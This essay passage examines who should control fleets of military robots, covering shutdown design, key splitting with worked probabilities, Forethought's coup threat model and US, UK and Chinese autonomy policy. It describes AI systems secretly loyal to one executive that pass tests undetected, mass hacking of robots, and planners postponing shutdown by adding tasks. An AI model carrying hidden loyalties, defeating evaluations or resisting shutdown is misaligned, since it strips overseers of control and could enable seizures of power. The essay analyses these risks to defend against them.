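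The rule "never resist shutdown" also has to allow for machines that can't safely lose power at once. A drone has to land first, and a robot lifting a patient has to lower the patient. Designers should fix the shutdown sequence in advance and keep it short, so that the robot's planner can't postpone shutdown by adding tasks.

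## Many robots under one authority

The case for having armed robots refuse unlawful orders is strong, and it grows stronger as more of them answer to the same person. An unlawful order to the steel plant's robot could hurt someone at one site. If an army commands ten thousand drones and walking machines with one credential, one unlawful order could send them all into the capital, and an enemy who stole the credential could take control of them all.

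Even robots that weren't built as weapons can be dangerous when one authority controls many of them. A company that steers every delivery robot in a country from one server could use them to block roads, and flaws in cloud accounts have already exposed hundreds of thousands of household robots at once.

### The case for one headquarters

When every order comes from one office, investigators know whom to question after a mistake. That office can take every robot that has a dangerous flaw out of service and send out the repair the same day. It can also switch robots off after a ceasefire, so that no local commander can keep using them to fight.

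Large forces also need coordination. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month. Its Delta software gives units a shared map, tells friend from foe and keeps drones out of one another's way. CSIS wants the US military to own a similar system that can direct any drone, regardless of maker, partly so that no company's chief executive can withdraw it.

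Delta is weaker evidence for central command than it first appears. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas, and CSIS credits its success to serving those units rather than letting a commander micromanage the whole force. Units can use the same map without sharing a key, but recall is harder to decentralise because somebody has to be able to stop every unit.

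### One key or ten

Take an invented force of 1,000 robots, and assume that a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any given key in a year. The army can use one key for everything or give each of ten units its own key for 100 robots. If the thefts are independent, the results are:

| | One key | Ten unit keys |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing any robots | 2% | 18% |
| Average number lost | 20 | 20 |
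| Chance of losing at least half the force | 2% | Less than one in a million |

Dividing the keys leaves the average loss unchanged and makes a small theft nine times as likely. Dividing them is still worthwhile if the harm rises much faster than the number of robots, as it would if 500 robots could seize a government and 100 couldn't. The case for dividing them is weaker for a fleet of vacuums, where the harm is roughly proportional to the number of homes.

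As with the plant's approval keys, a shared flaw would raise that tiny figure, to about 0.5% if a quarter of each key's risk came from a flaw common to all ten.

A usurper who already commands the force doesn't have to steal credentials. With human troops, an unlawful order has to pass through many people who might refuse it, delay it or warn a journalist. Replacing those troops with robots that obey any order with a valid credential removes those people from the chain of command.

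### How robots could carry out a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), starting from the fact that even dictators need others to fight and govern for them. In established democracies, soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so an officer who plans a coup will struggle to find followers.

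The argument assumes AI far more capable than anything available when it was written in April 2025. These systems would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. Competition between armies would push governments to deploy the robots, perhaps in a crisis that left no time for proper safeguards. A coup wouldn't require replacing the whole army with robots, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

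A head of state could gain control of the robots openly. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that the robots follow presidential orders, and the designers could train them to obey both the law and the president without deciding which comes first. When the two conflicted, the robots would sometimes favour the president.

Military robots could have loyalties hidden from the army that uses them. An executive at an AI company could direct obedient AI systems to build successors that secretly serve the executive. Each generation would pass this loyalty to the next, until one designed military robots that shared it. Testing the finished robots might not reveal the loyalty, since the systems that built them could have designed them to pass. The Binghamton group's trigger words are a crude form of hidden loyalty, though they served no long-term plan.

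Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could also break into the robots. Hacking thousands of machines would be more feasible if one company's AI had designed most of them, because they might share a few flaws. In the last route Forethought describes, a company with automated factories could secretly build its own force instead of taking over the army's.

Forethought's main proposal is that no one person should control enough military robots to stage a coup. Small groups of robots could answer to separate junior officers, or large groups could need approval from several senior people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also recommends that armies buy robots from several suppliers who use AI from different companies, and fit them with a remote off switch that doesn't depend on a neural network behaving as intended. More tentatively, it suggests barring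 fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

The paper acknowledges significant uncertainty about which rules would work best, and that a powerful leader might remove many of them on the way to seizing power. It argues that the rules would still help, because some leaders would attempt a coup only if they had an easy opportunity.

### Where the argument is open to challenge

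Robots are still far from fully replacing soldiers. CSIS finds that a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, and judges that nobody has yet fielded a weapon that handles everything from route planning to attack, although Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Robots also need people to charge, load and repair them. Forethought assumes that machines will take over this work too. Until they do, a few hundred mechanics could stop a coup by staying home, but given the pace of AI progress, it would be unwise to rely on this for long.

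Human soldiers are also an unreliable safeguard against coups. Forethought itself counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all with human troops. In a country where soldiers often follow ambitious generals, robots that reliably refused to join a coup could make one less likely. The danger comes from robots that put one person's orders above everything else, and an army can choose a different design.

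Events since 2025 have cast doubt on one of the proposed safeguards. Forethought hoped that suppliers' contracts would restrain governments, because a government can't change a company's terms by itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took what the Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

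The government has a fair point, since voters never chose the executives who would hold such a veto. But removing the company's veto leaves one fewer outsider who can object, and nobody has given a court or legislature an equivalent power.

CSIS's proposal, which doesn't discuss coups, would also weaken the protection that several suppliers provide. An army that bought drones from ten companies could still lose control of them all if one program gave the orders. CSIS recognizes that this software matters as much as the weapons, and wants the official definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

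### Robots that put the law first

A robot could refuse to join a coup because the coup is illegal. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that designers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the person they work for. Their reasoning starts from the law on human agents. The law holds employees accountable when they break it for an employer, so that employers can't profit by having someone else do the damage. An AI agent with no duty to obey the law would give its employer a way around this rule.

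The law is a more public standard for the robot than its own prediction of harm, because legislators wrote it and a commander can read it before giving an order. But somebody still has to interpret it. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders robots to clear the parliament building. The government's lawyers call the order legal, and a court rules that it isn't.

If the robots accept the government lawyers' reading of the law, they offer no protection against the president. If they wait for the court's ruling, they need a way to authenticate it, and a thief with the court's key could paralyse the army. If they decide for themselves, the outcome depends on whoever trained them. Forethought adds that leaders could use AI to write legal justifications that the robots would accept. The planners that gave in to a scripted operator's reassurances would be unreliable at judging whether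 an order is constitutional.

Some laws also apply poorly to machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many offences depend on intent, which doesn't apply neatly to software, and that actions that are harmless when one person does them can be damaging at the speed and scale of AI. A rule that allows one police drone to fly over a street might also allow ten thousand drones to track all of a city's residents.

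An enemy could also exploit the legal rules the robots follow, for instance by painting hospital markings on an ammunition store. The same trick can fool human soldiers, but it is less likely to fool all of them at the same time.

A narrow rule is easier to check than the whole body of law. An army could build its armed robots to stay out of the capital unless the legislature has signed an order allowing them in. The robots would then have to verify a signature and their position, not settle a constitutional dispute. They would need more than satellite signals to confirm their position.

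In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says the responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That keeps a person answerable, but people who carry out a successful coup are unlikely to be tried for it.

### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the current rules for American autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its operator intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

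The directive also requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. Most fully autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend bases against incoming attacks.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that "appropriate" has no formal definition, and that the United States told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment varies with the situation. Outsiders also know little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department shares little about specific weapons.

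The directive's policy section sets no limit on how many weapons one person may command. It is mainly meant to prevent unintended attacks, whereas a usurper in command of the weapons would attack deliberately.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command", and the Pentagon must review the directive every year. The memorandum also requires agencies to prevent companies and adversaries from disabling the AI systems that American forces depend on, or materially modifying them without the government's knowledge and approval.

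The memorandum defines the chain of command as the line of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Read literally, this means a robot that respected the chain of command would owe no obedience to an officer with an unlawful objective. But the memorandum doesn't specify who decides what is lawful, or require the software to check. According to the note introducing Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators, which works badly if the person at the top of the chain is the one who needs to be held accountable.

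The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. In early December there was no sign of a published update, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, though the department could have issued a new version without announcing it. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego had questioned the short deadline. Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents, and that the United States could lose access to bases abroad as a result.

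Congress may set firmer rules. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe for manual control. The Arms Control Association reports that weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, and that the department would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. These provisions would make a single weapon easier to stop and investigate, but they contain less about who may command a thousand of them.

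The Pentagon is planning a headquarters for autonomous weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced it on 30 September to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will have its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command and 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

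Hegseth spoke of moving decisions and money closer to front-line units, and the memo describes the mission mainly as building and sustaining unmanned forces. Neither implies that one general will hold the key to every American drone. But a headquarters that helps choose the robots and their software will strongly influence how the robots check orders. Dividing the keys would be much easier at that stage than after the military has bought the robots.

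### Britain and China

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons. Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person can satisfy this by supervising the weapon as it works or by setting its limits beforehand. The British government has said it doesn't intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, whereas the American directive allows them with senior approval. The two policies may differ little in practice, since a weapon that follows preset limits could look fully autonomous to anyone it attacks.

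In a paper for UN talks the same year, China described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other features, work without human control throughout and can't be stopped once started. That definition makes the stop order central, but it allows a weapon a great deal of freedom as long as somebody can switch it off.

These policies concern whether a human controls the weapon, and a lone usurper would meet that condition. The rule "respect the chain of command" also protects different things in different countries. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, so Chinese robots that followed this rule perfectly would serve the party's leadership.

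### Dividing the keys

An army can split command authority by storing several public keys on each robot, with a list of the orders each key can authorize. One key could permit movement, another could arm the weapons, and a third could only make the robot stop or return. Code locks on nuclear weapons similarly separated possession from use. A thief with only the movement key couldn't fire the weapons, but could still use a column of robots to block a bridge or run people over.

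The recall key needs more protection than its modest powers suggest. At the steel plant, a false stop means one missed gauge reading, but a false stop across an army could lose a war or help a usurper take power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president hacks the military's robots, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law. Each unit should therefore have its own recall key, and recalling the whole force should require several signatures.

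Unit-level keys bring back officers who can refuse. A general who wants the whole force has to persuade or replace them one by one, which takes time and creates witnesses. But a coup may need only a few of them. Suppose there are 100 units, and each officer has an independent 5% chance of joining. The chance that at least three join is

1 − 0.95^100 − 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 − 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95^98 ≈ 0.88

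The other 97 or so units therefore have to be able to intervene, since refusing to take part may not be enough. If their robots need the general's signature to move, the general can prevent them from intervening by withholding it.

Independent offices, such as courts, can be given the power to approve or veto the most dangerous orders, such as using armed robots inside the country. Jamming a court's messages blocks an order that needs its approval, but lets through an order that goes ahead unless the court objects. Requiring approval is safer against a coup, but too slow for shooting down an incoming missile, so an army would have to exempt narrow kinds of defence.

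A tamper-evident log can show afterwards which key signed an order, but it can't stop the order. People who expect an investigation may still behave better. To keep the contents secret, the army could mix each entry with random data, so that nobody can guess it, and send a court only the hash. The court could later check the full log against the hashes. This helps only if the court still has power when it reads the log.

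| Measure | Against a thief | Against a lawful commander who acts unlawfully |
|---|---|---|
| One key for the force | None; one theft is enough | None |
| Separate keys for movement, arming and recall | Limits what each stolen key can do | Works if the commander can't replace the other keyholders |
| Approval by independent offices | The thief must steal several credentials | Blocks the order if at least one required office refuses |
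| Unit-level keys | Limits the theft to one unit | Officers can refuse, but a few willing units may suffice |
| Tamper-evident log | Helps trace the stolen key | Preserves evidence for a court that can still act |

A commander who can change the keys can quickly undo most of these protections. So can anyone who can sign the robots' software, since an update could delete the list of keys. Key changes and software updates should therefore require the strictest approval, including at least one signature from an office whose staff the commander can't appoint or dismiss. This will delay some urgent repairs, so an army could allow emergency updates that only disable a faulty function, and require the full set of signatures for anything that gives a robot new powers or changes who commands it.
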